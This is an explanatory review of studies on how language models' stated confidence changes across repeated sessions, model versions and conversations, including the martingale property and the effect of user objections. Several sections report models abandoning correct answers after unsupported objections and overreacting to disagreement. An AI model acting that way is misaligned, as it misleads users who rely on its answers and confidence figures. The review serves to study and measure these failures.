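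Most repetition studies record only the answers, not the model's confidence in them. In *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) asked open models each multiple-choice question ten times and counted an answer as consistent if it came up at least nine times. Small models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, typically answered 50% to 85% of the questions consistently. Three larger models reached 96% to 99% on general-knowledge questions at their best temperature, but they were often consistently wrong. Llama 3.3 70B answered 98% of the questions consistently, and 18% of all its answers were both consistent and wrong.

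At a higher temperature, a model answers fewer questions consistently, but its consistent answers are more likely to be right. Llama 3 8B answered 53% of the questions consistently at a temperature of 0.3, and 81% of those answers were right. At a temperature of 1.0, it answered 11% consistently, and 94% of those were right.

Current commercial models also sometimes change their answers. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared 150 pairs of replies to patients' questions about respiratory problems. The two replies were clinically consistent in 94% of pairs for ChatGPT-5.5, 89% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 85% for Grok 4.1. They contradicted each other outright in only one, three and five pairs, respectively.

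Disagreement among repeated answers gives some warning of errors. Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, sampled five answers to each of 130 prompts. The spread of the answers predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.64 for GPT-4o and 0.80 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, with GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 in between. However, Meyer and colleagues found that agreement was a poor substitute for stated confidence in the two newer models they tested, because independent replies often repeated the same mistake.

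### Rating rival answers separately

Asking for the model's confidence in each rival answer, in a separate prompt, exposes the problem with the actor's birth year more directly. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) introduces a method called DINCO that does this. Its example is a model that knows nothing about the actor Kang Ji-hwan and gives 60% confidence both that he was born in 1980 and that he was born in 1990. The total should be at most 100%, since he can't have been born in both years.

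Wang and Stengel-Eskin attribute this to suggestibility: a model becomes more confident in a claim because the claim is in the prompt. They point out that this may not be strictly irrational, since a mention of 1980 could be weak evidence for it. If the model rated all the candidates in one prompt, it could use simple arithmetic to make the figures add up to 100%, which would hide the problem.

DINCO first has the model generate plausible rival answers, then collects a confidence $f(c)$ in each one separately. It divides the confidence in the original answer $c_0$ by the total:

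$$f_{\text{norm}}(c_0) = \frac{f(c_0)}{\max\left(1,\ f(c_0) + \sum_c w(c)\,f(c)\right)}.$$

The weight $w(c)$ is small for rivals that duplicate one another or don't contradict the original answer. If a model gives 90% to its answer and 60% and 50% to two distinct rivals that contradict it, the total is 200% and the corrected confidence is 45%. The divisor is the maximum of the total and 1, so the original confidence doesn't change when the total is below 100%. DINCO then averages the result with the share of sampled replies that agree with the answer.

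The correction relies on totals being higher when the model knows less. On 1,000 trivia questions, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had a higher mean and median total for questions it got wrong, but many wrong answers also had totals near zero. The answer the model was most likely to generate matched the one it rated highest on only 592 of the 1,000 questions.

DINCO lowered this model's ECE from 0.240 to 0.097. That test, like most of the others, used P(True) rather than stated confidence. Wang and Stengel-Eskin also tested stated percentages with two commercial models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. They used the same 914 questions for both models, after excluding 86 on which Gemini had returned an error.

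| Source of the confidence | GPT-4.1 ECE | GPT-4.1 AUROC | Gemini ECE | Gemini AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several guesses, with percentages, in one reply | 0.338 | 0.632 | 0.535 | 0.566 |
| Separate percentages divided by their total | 0.213 | 0.607 | 0.208 | 0.595 |
| DINCO | 0.161 | 0.605 | 0.079 | 0.697 |
| Agreement among sampled answers | 0.220 | 0.750 | 0.170 | 0.748 |

Dividing by the total removed much of the overconfidence, but agreement among sampled answers still ranked right answers above wrong ones more reliably. DINCO is the better choice for an overseer who wants a believable percentage, and sampling is better for one who only wants to know which answers to check first.

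### Facts that change with the context

A model that gives the same answer in every new session may still change it when the prompt contains more than the question. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took 995 questions that the open model Qwen3-30B had answered correctly in all 30 samples. When they added interfering context to the prompt, accuracy fell to 33.8%. In their example, the model consistently named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but switched to Jacob Palis after other AI agents in the conversation had agreed on Palis.

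Xu and colleagues call the interference mild, which is debatable when several peers give the same wrong answer, because a reasoner who knows nothing about the peers might treat their agreement as evidence. In other versions of the test, the peers discuss true facts about the wrong person without answering the question, which is closer to irrelevant context. The drop to 33.8% comes from a pilot study and is larger than the drops in the main experiments, where peer interference reduced the same model's accuracy to between 49% and 88%, depending on the group of questions. The 49% figure comes from a group of only 36 questions.

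The groups came from a measure that Xu and colleagues call neighbor-consistency belief. For each fact, they also test the model on about eight related facts, such as other events in the same person's career. If the model gives the right answer to the main question with frequency $p_0$ and to the $m$ related questions with frequencies $p_1, \dots, p_m$, the score is

$$S = p_0\,(p_1 p_2 \cdots p_m)^{1/m}.$$

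A model scores 0.77 if it is always right on the main question but right 100%, 90%, 80% and 50% of the time on four related ones. Across four open models of about 30 billion parameters, answers in the top 35% by this score lost 11 to 19 points of accuracy under peer interference, while those in the bottom 35% lost 23 to 29 points. Repeating the main questions couldn't have separated these groups, because the models had answered nearly all the main questions correctly every time.

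The study measured answers, so it doesn't show whether stated confidence would have fallen along with accuracy. The score also requires known answers to the related questions. Still, the study gives a reason to doubt that stable answers to a repeated question predict how a model will behave in ordinary use, where a new session may include search results, documents or stored memories.

### Repeated questions with memory off

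The LessWrong post is one of the few investigations that recorded both answers and stated confidence across repeated sessions. Its author asked Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Opus 4.6, ChatGPT-5-mini and Grok 4.2 Fast for the total playing time, in hours, of a sports league's 2023 season, and for a confidence from 0% to 100%. Each question was asked in a new session with memory off and web search on. The author asked about eight leagues, five times per model in each of two runs, and averaged the 320 replies in groups of five to get 64 data points.

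Average stated confidence had almost no relation to average accuracy ($R^2 = 0.02$). Gemini 3 Flash stated 90% confidence in one answer that was nearly 30% off. But the spread of the five answers tracked accuracy closely ($R^2 = 0.94$).

The second result is partly arithmetic. The author measured accuracy by how far each number was from the truth, rather than marking it right or wrong. If four answers are exact and the fifth is off by 30%, average accuracy falls by 6 points and the standard deviation rises to about 13% of the true value. Doubling the error doubles both the drop in accuracy and the standard deviation, so the calculation alone makes the two measures move together.

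The first result also has limits. All the questions follow one template. The author chose leagues with widely varying internet coverage and dropped two of the original ten after failing to verify their answers. Since 93% of the replies were within 10% of the truth, there was little variation in accuracy for confidence to track. A model might also reasonably interpret the request as asking for its chance of being exactly right rather than close. Web search adds variation too, since the results may differ between sessions. The post describes the work as exploratory. Its even higher $R^2$ of 0.995 comes from only 52 of the 64 points, because the author excluded cases in which the model had declined to answer a simpler question about the league.

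### Changes across time and model versions

Very few studies seem to examine how stated confidence changes over calendar time or between model versions. Developers publish little that would help. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) found no calibration metrics in the technical reports of major model releases after GPT-4, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.6.

Researchers have measured drift in other kinds of output. According to Kaplan, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large changes on several tasks. They also found rates of 2.8% and 7.0% for the same version giving a different answer when asked again. Another study in Kaplan's review tested ChatGPT-5 twice through the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.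 A customer using that name would have had no obvious sign of the change.

In ConfidenceBench, Claude Opus 4.6 had little more than half the ECE of Claude Opus 4.1, so a correction fitted to the older model's percentages might be wrong for the newer one. But the models also gave different answers, so the ECE figures don't show whether they would have stated different confidence in the same answer. To find out, a researcher would have to save a set of questions and answers, ask each version to rate them in several new sessions, and check whether the ratings differ more between versions than between sessions of the same version.

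## When confidence should change within a conversation

A user who repeats a question in a new session tells the model nothing new, so its confidence should stay the same. If the user supplies evidence within a conversation, the model should use Bayes' rule to change its confidence by an amount that depends on how strong the evidence is.

Suppose a model states 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time when it does so. Its user objects to 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones (the figures are invented). Of 100 such answers, 80 are right, and the user objects to 16 of them. The other 20 are wrong, and the user objects to 12 of those. That makes 28 objections, 16 of them to right answers, so after an objection the model should be 16/28, or 57%, sure. The calculation is shorter with odds:

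$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{objection})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{objection})} = \frac{0.8}{0.2}\times\frac{0.2}{0.6} = \frac{4}{3}.$$

The second fraction compares how often the user objects to right and to wrong answers. If the user objects equally often to both, the fraction equals 1 and the model should stay at 80%. An objection can even be a reason for more confidence if the user objects mostly to right answers, as someone with a common misconception may. Swapping the two rates in the example makes the odds 12 to 1, or 92% confidence.

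Suppose the user objects again without giving a reason. Most people who have just said that an answer is wrong will say so again if the model doesn't change it, whether or not they are right. The second objection therefore adds almost no evidence, and the model should stay at about 57%. If it gave each repetition the same weight as the first objection, its confidence would fall to 31% after the second objection and 13% after the third. An objection made after checking the parish register would be new evidence, because what the user found there depends on where Babbage was born.

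In the Babbage example at the start, the model's confidence fell from 80% to 40% after the user said "I think that's wrong". The odds fell by a factor of six, from 4 to 2/3, which is correct only if this user objects six times as often to wrong answers as to right ones. Models and researchers rarely know such rates, so it is hard to say that any particular change was too large. Researchers can more easily check whether the changes follow a pattern over many conversations.

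### The martingale property

Silence is evidence too. The user in the example accepts 64 of the 80 right answers and 8 of the 20 wrong ones, so an answer that draws no objection deserves 64/72, or 89%. The model will face an objection 28% of the time, and

$$0.28 \times 57\% + 0.72 \times 89\% = 80\%.$$

A rational reasoner's expected later confidence equals its present confidence, which is called the martingale property. Even if the user's reply is certain to change a model's confidence, the possible rises and falls, weighted by their probabilities, should cancel out. If the model's expected confidence after the reply is lower than its present confidence, its present confidence is too high.

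Let $C_1, C_2, \dots$ be a model's successive confidences in one fixed answer. They are calibrated jointly with their own history if $P(Y=1 \mid C_1,\dots,C_t) = C_t$ at every step, so that accuracy matches the latest figure whatever the earlier ones were. The martingale property then follows in two lines:

$$\begin{aligned}
E[C_{t+1}\mid C_1,\dots,C_t] &= E\bigl[P(Y=1\mid C_1,\dots,C_{t+1})\,\big|\,C_1,\dots,C_t\bigr]\\
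&= P(Y=1\mid C_1,\dots,C_t) = C_t.
\end{aligned}$$

The first line uses joint calibration at step $t+1$. The second averages over the possible values of $C_{t+1}$ and uses joint calibration at step $t$.

A model's confidence can be calibrated at each step of a conversation and still change predictably. The invented calibrated model gives 90% on easy questions and 50% on hard ones in its sharp wording, and 70% on everything in its flat wording. If a conversation starts with the sharp wording and moves to the flat one, every 90% falls to 70% and every 50% rises to 70%. Both sets of figures are calibrated, but anyone who has seen the first can predict the change. In the opposite order, the first figures don't reveal which way confidence will move, because 70% is followed by 90% or 50% equally often, just as if the model had learned in between which questions were easy.

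The property doesn't guarantee accuracy. The invented overconfident model satisfies it by giving 95% forever.

### The Martingale Score

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned the property into a test that needs no right answers. They fit a straight line that predicts each change in belief from the belief before it:

$$b_{\text{after}} - b_{\text{before}} = \beta_0 + M\, b_{\text{before}} + \varepsilon.$$

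The slope $M$ is the Martingale Score, which should be close to zero for a rational reasoner. With a score of 0.10, a belief that starts 50 points higher than another gains 5 points more at the next step. He et al. call a positive score *belief entrenchment* because the model's reasoning tends to favour what it already leaned towards. A zero score doesn't prove that a model is rational. If every belief rose by 10 points at each step, the constant $\beta_0$ would account for the rise and the slope would be zero.

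The study tested six models: GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Llama 4 Scout and Maverick. The models forecast events from the prediction sites Metaculus and Polymarket, judged contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and decided whether a machine-learning conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews. Each model did this with no system prompt, with a prompt to think critically, and with a prompt to argue only for its existing belief. Across the 54 combinations of model, task and prompt with step-by-step reasoning, the score was positive in 51. The three exceptions were all in paper review with the one-sided prompt.

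The average score per reasoning step was 0.037 in forecasting, 0.086 in paper review and 0.103 on contested opinions. The critical-thinking prompt made little difference. Averaged over all domains and both forms of reasoning, the score was 0.072 with that prompt and 0.075 with none. In the second form of reasoning, two copies of a model debated each other. For forecasting questions, 12 of the 18 debate scores were negative, and none differed significantly from zero.

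A positive score can occur even when the reasoning is good. Suppose a model is too cautious at first, starting at 60% on questions where 80% is right and at 40% where 20% is right, and then reasons its way to the correct figures. Its high beliefs rise and its low ones fall, so the score is positive. The forecasting results count against this explanation, because settings with scores further from zero had worse Brier scores. Where the Martingale Score was near zero, the Brier score was slightly better than the 0.25 of a constant 50% forecast. Where it was about 0.04, the Brier score was worse than 0.25. He and colleagues could not show the same link in paper review, which they attributed to noisy acceptance decisions, and the link can't be tested on contested opinions because they have no right answers.

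The beliefs in this study are a judge model's probabilities rather than stated confidence. The judge, usually GPT-4o, read the reasoning as an independent observer and gave its own probability after each step. The score therefore describes how the text would change a reader's beliefs. GPT-4o's probabilities correlated at 0.88 and 0.72 with those of two human readers, on fewer than 200 beliefs each, and at 0.75 to 0.78 with those of other judge models.

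### Reading errors, over-reaction and under-reaction

A judge's readings contain errors, and errors bias the slope. If a reading is too high by chance, the next one will probably be lower, and the belief will seem to have fallen. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, worked out the size of this effect. Let the true beliefs have variance $V$, and let each reading add an independent error with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The error enters the starting belief with a plus sign and the change with a minus sign, so a perfectly rational reasoner gets a slope of

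$$-\frac{\sigma^2}{V + \sigma^2}.$$

The table of repeated sessions in the previous section shows how large this effect can be. The variance was 320 between questions and 70 within them. If the model were asked those questions twice, regressing the change in its confidence on its first confidence would give a slope of about −70/390, or −0.18, even though it had received no new evidence. The slope equals the reliability coefficient of 0.82 minus 1, so any model whose confidence varies between repeats will seem to violate the martingale property.

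Akke and colleagues checked the formula on a simulated agent that updated exactly by Bayes' rule. With noise added to its beliefs, the ordinary slope was −0.035, close to the predicted −0.040. Their correction uses three successive readings and replaces the slope with

$$\tilde M = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(b_{t+1}-b_t,\; b_{t-1})}{\operatorname{Cov}(b_t,\; b_{t-1})}.$$

The error in the earliest reading is unrelated to the errors in the later two, so on average it adds nothing to either covariance. The corrected slope for the simulated agent was 0.002.

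Independent errors push the slope down, so they can't explain the positive scores that He and colleagues found, and the true scores would be higher if anything. But the errors in that study may not be independent, because the judge saw the whole chain of reasoning and filled in the beliefs for all the steps in one reply. The instructions were to use only the steps up to each point, which is hard to do after reading the ending. Suppose a belief starts at 50% and is equally likely to move to 70% or 30%, but the judge, having seen the ending, records the start as 55% before a rise and 45% before a fall. The recorded start then predicts the direction of the move, so the score is positive even though the true belief was a martingale. A judge that saw one step at a time would avoid this problem.

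In their own experiments, Akke and colleagues found the opposite of entrenchment, with models giving too much weight to new data. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi 2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7 chose batches of chemistry and biology experiments, saw the results, and chose again. After each batch, GPT-5-mini read the model's reasoning and estimated how strongly that model believed each ingredient belonged to the best combination. Even with the correction, slopes were negative at every step, meaning that high beliefs fell and low ones rose more than they should have.

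A second measure gave the same result. For a rational reasoner, the expected squared change in confidence equals the expected fall in uncertainty, measured as $p(1-p)$. In the example of the objecting user, the squared change averages 0.020, which matches the average fall in uncertainty from 0.160 to 0.140. The models' confidence changed more than this equality allows, and about three times as much on the first update as on later ones. The over-reaction persisted when the researchers replaced the chemical names with arbitrary labels such as car brands, so it didn't depend on knowledge of chemistry.

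The two studies may not conflict, as Akke and colleagues point out. The models in the study by He and colleagues reasoned without new information, while those in the other study received new measurements after every batch. In a conversation, a model sometimes reasons without new information and sometimes receives it.

A third study, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu's *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), measured the size of each update directly. Three open models played repeated games against an opponent of one of two types, and the correct update after each move could be calculated. If one type plays a move 70% of the time and the other 30%, seeing that move should multiply the odds between the types by 7/3. The researchers used a probe to read the models' beliefs from their internal activity, and also asked the models to state them. In the early rounds, the beliefs probed from Llama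 3.1 70B changed by about the right amount. Later they changed too little, and by the tenth round the correlation between actual and correct updates had fallen to less than half its initial value. Stated beliefs followed Bayes' rule less closely than probed beliefs from the beginning.

Models have overreacted to laboratory data and underreacted late in a long game, so an overseer can't correct for both errors by always discounting, or always exaggerating, changes in a model's confidence.

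### Confidence as clues accumulate

In the simplest case, confidence should change because the user keeps giving true and useful clues. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* tests this case on Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (7 and 72 billion). In two of its four datasets, the model guesses a secret object or city from a series of questions and answers. The other two contain quiz questions whose clues become more specific. After each clue, the model gives its best answer, and the researchers measure its confidence in that answer.

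The researchers expected confidence to rise as the clues came in. This is consistent with the martingale property, which concerns confidence in one fixed answer, because here the model can change its guess. Suppose two cities are equally likely, and the next clue will make one or the other 80% likely. The expected confidence in each city is still 50%, but confidence in the better guess is certain to rise to 80%. They also kept only the object and city games that another model had eventually solved, which favours helpful clues. A fall in confidence can still be right at a particular turn, such as when a clue rules out the leading guess.

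To compare conversations of different lengths, the researchers grouped turns by the fraction of the conversation completed, then averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy over the groups. When models stated their confidence without reasoning first, this gap was between 39 and 75 points in all 16 combinations of model and dataset. In the city game, the models were right on fewer than 20% of turns, but their stated confidence was usually above 65%.

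They also tested whether confidence responded to the clues or just to the length of the conversation. In some runs they replaced the latest clue with filler, such as the question "Is this a valid hint?" and the answer "Yes". The average stated confidence in the city game changed as follows.

| Model | Before the turn | After filler | After a real clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.9% | 89.5% | 87.7% |
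| Llama 3.1 70B | 71.3% | 73.7% | 83.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.9% | 67.8% | 59.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 76.4% | 73.1% | 82.7% |

The two large models responded mainly to the real clue. The smallest Llama hardly responded to the clue or the filler, and Qwen2.5 7B became less confident after real information. P(True) was more sensitive to length. For Qwen2.5 72B, it rose by 15 points after filler, about half the rise after a real clue.

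A further problem with Llama 3.1 70B was that its stated confidence tended to fall slightly as the clues accumulated (Kendall's $\tau$ of −0.11) when the researchers asked about the true city at every turn instead of the model's current guess. Every other combination of model and dataset had a positive $\tau$.

The researchers got the best results by asking a new question, whether the clues so far are *sufficient* to make the answer the only correct one, and using the token probability of a yes. With Llama 3.1 70B in the city game, this probability had an average gap of only 5 points, and it fell from 14% to 3% after filler. However, it measures something slightly different from the chance of being right, and should sometimes be lower, because a lucky guess can be right when the clues are insufficient.

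Finally, the researchers gave the models the same clues as a summary in one prompt. Accuracy changed by less than a percentage point on average. In the city game, Llama 3.1 8B's stated confidence fell from 87% to 73%, while the 70B version's rose from 81% to 88%. Both formats contained the same evidence, so these changes show that the models' confidence was not robust to rewording.

### Conversations that add no evidence

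When a model answers the same question several times in a row, its earlier answers give it no new information about the world. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) relied on this in *From Drift to Coherence* to test two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B, for drift. They prompted each model to write a sequence of answers to one multiple-choice question and recorded the token probability of each option before every answer. Falck and colleagues (2024) had found violations of the martingale property on artificial tasks such as generating random numbers, and Kim and colleagues wanted to know whether ordinary questions produced them too.

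In the researchers' example, the average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. A model that settles has not necessarily become rational, since steady averages are only one requirement of rationality.

Kim and colleagues reduced the drift in two ways. They added to the prompt a few "seed" answers that the model had given when asked the question separately. They also fine-tuned the model so that its early probabilities matched its later ones. For Llama 3.1 8B on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, this kind of coherence was only loosely related to accuracy and calibration.

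| Method | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| One direct answer | 78% | 0.107 |
| Repeated answers, no seeds | 50% | 0.127 |
| Repeated answers, five seeds | 78% | 0.197 |
| Fine-tuned model, five seeds | 77% | 0.067 |

Without seeds, the repeated answers were much less accurate than a single one, so the probabilities had settled on worse values. Five seeds reduced the drift and restored the accuracy but made calibration worse than it was without seeds. Only the fine-tuned model had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than the direct answer. Kim and colleagues conclude that coherence over time doesn't ensure calibration. They measured token probabilities, not stated confidence.

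Asking a model to elaborate also continues a conversation without adding evidence. Harshavardhan (2026), in *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 change their stated confidence in response to their own earlier replies. In one condition, the model received each question followed by four prompts such as "Can you explain your reasoning step by step?" In another, it received the original question five times in separate sessions.

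Claude's stated confidence fell by an average of 3.2 points between the first and fifth turns, which was statistically significant. GPT-5.2's rose by 0.7 points and Gemini's by 0.1, and neither change was significant. No model's confidence changed on factual questions, where it was already close to 100%. Each condition had only 15 questions, five of them open-ended. Claude's confidence fell by 9.4 points on those five, which accounts for nearly all of its overall drop. One follow-up prompt also asked what the model was least confident about, which might make any speaker more cautious.

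In Harshavardhan's study, Gemini's expected calibration error (ECE) was about 0.33 at both the first and last turns of the long conversations, but it fell from 0.327 to 0.005 when the model received the same question again in a new session. Harshavardhan interprets the fall as a natural improvement that the long conversation prevents, but a model has no way to improve from one separate session to the next.

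The scoring is a more likely explanation. The open-ended questions have no single correct answer, and the paper reports accuracy scores near zero for them. If a model states nearly 100% confidence on all 15 questions and the scoring counts the five open-ended answers as wrong, its ECE is about 5/15, or 0.333. If the scoring counts them as right or leaves them out, the ECE is close to zero. Gemini's results fit this pattern well. In the long conversations, its ECE was 0.331, 0.199, 0.332, 0.066 and 0.333 on successive turns, while its average confidence ended within 0.1 points of where it began. GPT-5.2's ECE jumped from 0.059 to 0.629 between the fourth and fifth turns. Swings that large suggest a problem with the grading, and the calibration results should carry little weight until someone repeats the study with questions that have definite answers.

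### Confidence as readiness to commit

These tests assume that stated confidence is an estimate of the chance of being right. Kumaran (2026) questions this assumption in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*. In the first phase, a model answered a question and stated its confidence, without being told what would follow. In the second, it was shown its answer and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". Kumaran then compared how well the stated confidence predicted that choice with how well it predicted whether the answer was right.

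The eight models included GPT-4o, Gemma 4 31B, Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2 Think, and the questions ranged from factual ones to *Humanity's Last Exam*. Over 46 combinations of model, dataset and prompt, stated confidence predicted the later choice better than it predicted correctness, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average. For token probability, the average difference was close to zero.

That difference alone doesn't show that stated confidence measures something other than correctness. If a model withheld every answer below 70% confidence, its confidence would perfectly predict whether it gave an answer, even if it predicted correctness poorly. For the four models that answered without extended reasoning, Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probability could account for. The remainder still predicted whether the model gave an answer, with a median AUROC of 0.64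 for confidence given as a label, but its median AUROC for correctness was 0.49, no better than chance. This test depends on token probability capturing most of the model's information about whether its answer is right. Kumaran treats token probability as only a partial measure for the reasoning models, whose uncertainty is spread over a long chain of thought.

The decision also seems to form early. In Gemma 4 31B, a probe on the network's activity just after the answer predicted the model's later choice with an AUROC of 0.94, before the prompt offering that choice appeared. The best AUROC for predicting whether the answer was correct from the same position was about 0.66.

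If a model's stated confidence reflects how willing it is to stand by its answer, that confidence could stay at 90% through a long conversation even if the evidence has changed. It could also fall because the user is displeased, even if the user has given no reason to doubt the answer.

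## What user pushback does to confidence

After a user disputes an answer, "the model's confidence" can mean its confidence in the original answer or in its current one. Suppose a model answers London at 80% confidence and, after an objection, switches to Cambridge at 90%. The stated confidence has risen, but the model's confidence in London can now be at most 10%. Some researchers track confidence in the original answer to see whether the objection moved it too far. Others measure confidence in the current answer because that is the figure a user has to act on.

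### Advice from an adviser of stated accuracy

Bayes' rule gives the right change in confidence only if the model knows how reliable the objector is. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) provided this information by stating the objector's reliability in the prompt.

Their first prompt asks a question with two options, such as whether the latitude of Ban Pa Sak is 16.8 or 25.3. The second prompt repeats the question and adds advice from another language model, along with that model's accuracy, from 50% (chance) to 100%. This adviser is fictitious, and the researchers chose its answers to fit each condition. The advice either agrees with the first answer, disagrees with it, or is replaced by "xx". The second prompt also either shows the model its own first answer or replaces it with "xx".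 Researchers can't hide a person's first answer this way, because people remember what they said.

The main experiment used Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, with 2,000 questions in each of 36 conditions. Confidence here means the probability the model assigns to an option's token, rather than a confidence level written in its answer. The researchers first divided the output layer's scores by a fitted constant, which lowered the ECE of the first answers to 0.09.

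If the model has confidence $p$ in its first answer and an adviser with accuracy $a$ disagrees, the ideal odds are

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-a}{a}.$$

A model that is 80% sure of an answer should lower its confidence to 73% when an adviser with 60% accuracy disagrees, and raise it to 86% when the same adviser agrees. The table shows how far, on average, the final confidence in the first answer was above or below this ideal.

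| First answer | Advice | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | None | +0.001 | −0.079 | −0.154 |
| Shown | None | +0.210 | +0.144 | +0.136 |
| Hidden | Agrees | +0.051 | +0.027 | −0.015 |
| Shown | Agrees | +0.090 | +0.069 | +0.047 |
| Hidden | Disagrees | −0.300 | −0.338 | −0.312 |
| Shown | Disagrees | +0.086 | +0.007 | −0.250 |

When Gemma 3 12B received no advice and could not see its first answer, its confidence was almost exactly ideal on average, though individual figures could still be wrong because errors in opposite directions cancel in this score. Showing the model its own answer raised its confidence by about 21 points, although the answer contained no new information. When its answer was hidden and the adviser disagreed, its confidence ended 30 points too low.

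With the answer hidden, Gemma's confidence changed 2.58 times as much as it should have after opposing advice, and 1.095 times as much after supporting advice. In the example of a model that is 80% sure, overweighting by 2.58 would make confidence fall 19 points, to 61%, instead of the correct 7. The excess must come from the less reliable advisers, because when an adviser who is always right disagrees, the ideal confidence is zero and the model's confidence can't fall below that.

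Gemma also switched answers more readily than a Bayesian would. With two options, a Bayesian should switch only when the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. When an adviser with 60% accuracy disagreed, Gemma usually switched unless its confidence was above 92%. At 70% accuracy, the threshold was 96%. Even at 50% accuracy, when the advice was worthless, Gemma usually switched if its confidence was below 77%.

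### When the model can see its own answer

In an ordinary chat, the model can still see its first answer, which raises its confidence in that answer, while its overreaction to disagreement lowers it. For Gemma 3 27B, the two effects nearly cancel, leaving a deviation of only 0.007 from the ideal. This could be mistaken for sound reasoning, but the model's confidence would be 34 points below the ideal if the first answer were removed from the prompt.

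Keeping the model's answer in view reduced switching much less for GPT-4o than for Gemma 3 12B. After opposing advice, GPT-4o switched in 84% of cases with its answer in view and 88% with it hidden, while Gemma switched in 39% and 85%. But GPT-4o's confidence figures are harder to interpret. With its answer hidden, about half of its shortfall after opposing advice was also present without advice, and its ECE on first answers was still 0.14 after rescaling. As Kim and Kang found, a correction fitted to one prompt may not work for another.

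Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the models were just copying the answer they were shown. They asked Gemma which of two numbers was even and, in some runs, replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma switched away from the planted wrong answer 75% of the time but from its own answer only 9% of the time, so its final answer still depended on the question.

In another version, the prompt attributed the visible answer to a different language model. The effect disappeared, with Gemma changing the answer in 33% of cases when it was visible and 31% when it was hidden. The researchers conclude that the model favours an answer because the answer is its own. But this prompt also included a statement that the other model's accuracy was unknown. The original prompt had no such statement about Gemma's own answer, which could account for some of the difference.

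The paper also argues that sycophancy alone can't explain its results. A sycophantic model would overweight agreement as well as disagreement, but these models overweighted mainly disagreement. The advice came from another AI system, and a user's objection could have a different effect because models are trained to satisfy users.

### Calibration after an objection

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, measured confidence in the current answer. Their score, ECE@T, is the ordinary ECE calculated only from the answers at turn T of a conversation. The model answered a question at turn 1, then received a message picked at random from a list of eight, including "Are you certain about that?", "That doesn't sound right to me" and "That is a stupid response! Think before you answer." One message suggested a different answer, but none gave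 evidence. The conversation ended when the model changed its answer or after five turns.

The researchers tested three small open models on 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. The table gives the ECE of stated confidence, in percentage points, before and after the first message.

| Model | TriviaQA | SciQ | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22 → 42 | 15 → 32 | 42 → 51 |
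| Qwen2.5 7B | 44 → 58 | 20 → 35 | 34 → 46 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 26 → 31 | 15 → 20 | 48 → 47 |

A model that gives up many correct answers after an objection can stay calibrated by stating less confidence in their replacements. Llama gave up far more correct answers than wrong ones, but its confidence didn't fall to match. Its calibration error on TriviaQA rose by as much as it would for a model that kept stating 90% confidence while its accuracy fell from 68% to 48%.

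The setup probably made the models give in more easily. A system prompt limited every reply to at most four words and forbade explanations, so the models couldn't check their answers in writing or defend them.

The objection must have distorted the models' confidence as well as their answers, because the same answers were better calibrated when the conversation was removed from the prompt. In a separate comparison, Zhang and colleagues measured the token probability of answers from later turns with only the original question in the prompt. For Llama's answers after the first message on TriviaQA, the ECE was 8%, compared with 26% with the conversation included. For Gemma it was 10% instead of 15%, and for Qwen 25% instead of 33%.

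This suggests that users could take an easy precaution after arguing with a model by copying its final answer into a new session and asking for a confidence there. However, the comparison used token probabilities, and Llama's stated confidence on TriviaQA was already off by 22 points before anyone objected.

### A trained correction

Zhang and colleagues' own remedy, MTCal, is a probe that reads the model's internal activity. To train it, they sorted the answers at each turn into bins by token probability and calculated the accuracy of each bin. They then trained the probe to output that accuracy for every answer in the bin, leaving the language model unchanged.

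On Llama's TriviaQA answers, the probe had an ECE of 5% before the first message and 2% after it. Across all nine combinations of model and dataset, its ECE after the message was between 2% and 9%. A probe trained only on TriviaQA worked nearly as well on the two other datasets. The Brier score improved less, from 0.222 for the unadjusted token probabilities to 0.200 for the probe over all turns of Llama's TriviaQA conversations.

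In one of the researchers' examples, a model names Henry IV as the first monarch of the House of Lancaster, and the probe's confidence in that answer is 65%. The user objects twice, the model repeats its answer each time, and the probe's confidence rises to 69% and then 75%. When the model switches to Henry of Grosmont, which is wrong, the probe's confidence drops to 44%. The rise after each objection makes sense for an observer if models keep right answers more often than wrong ones, because an answer the model keeps after an objection is then more likely to be right.

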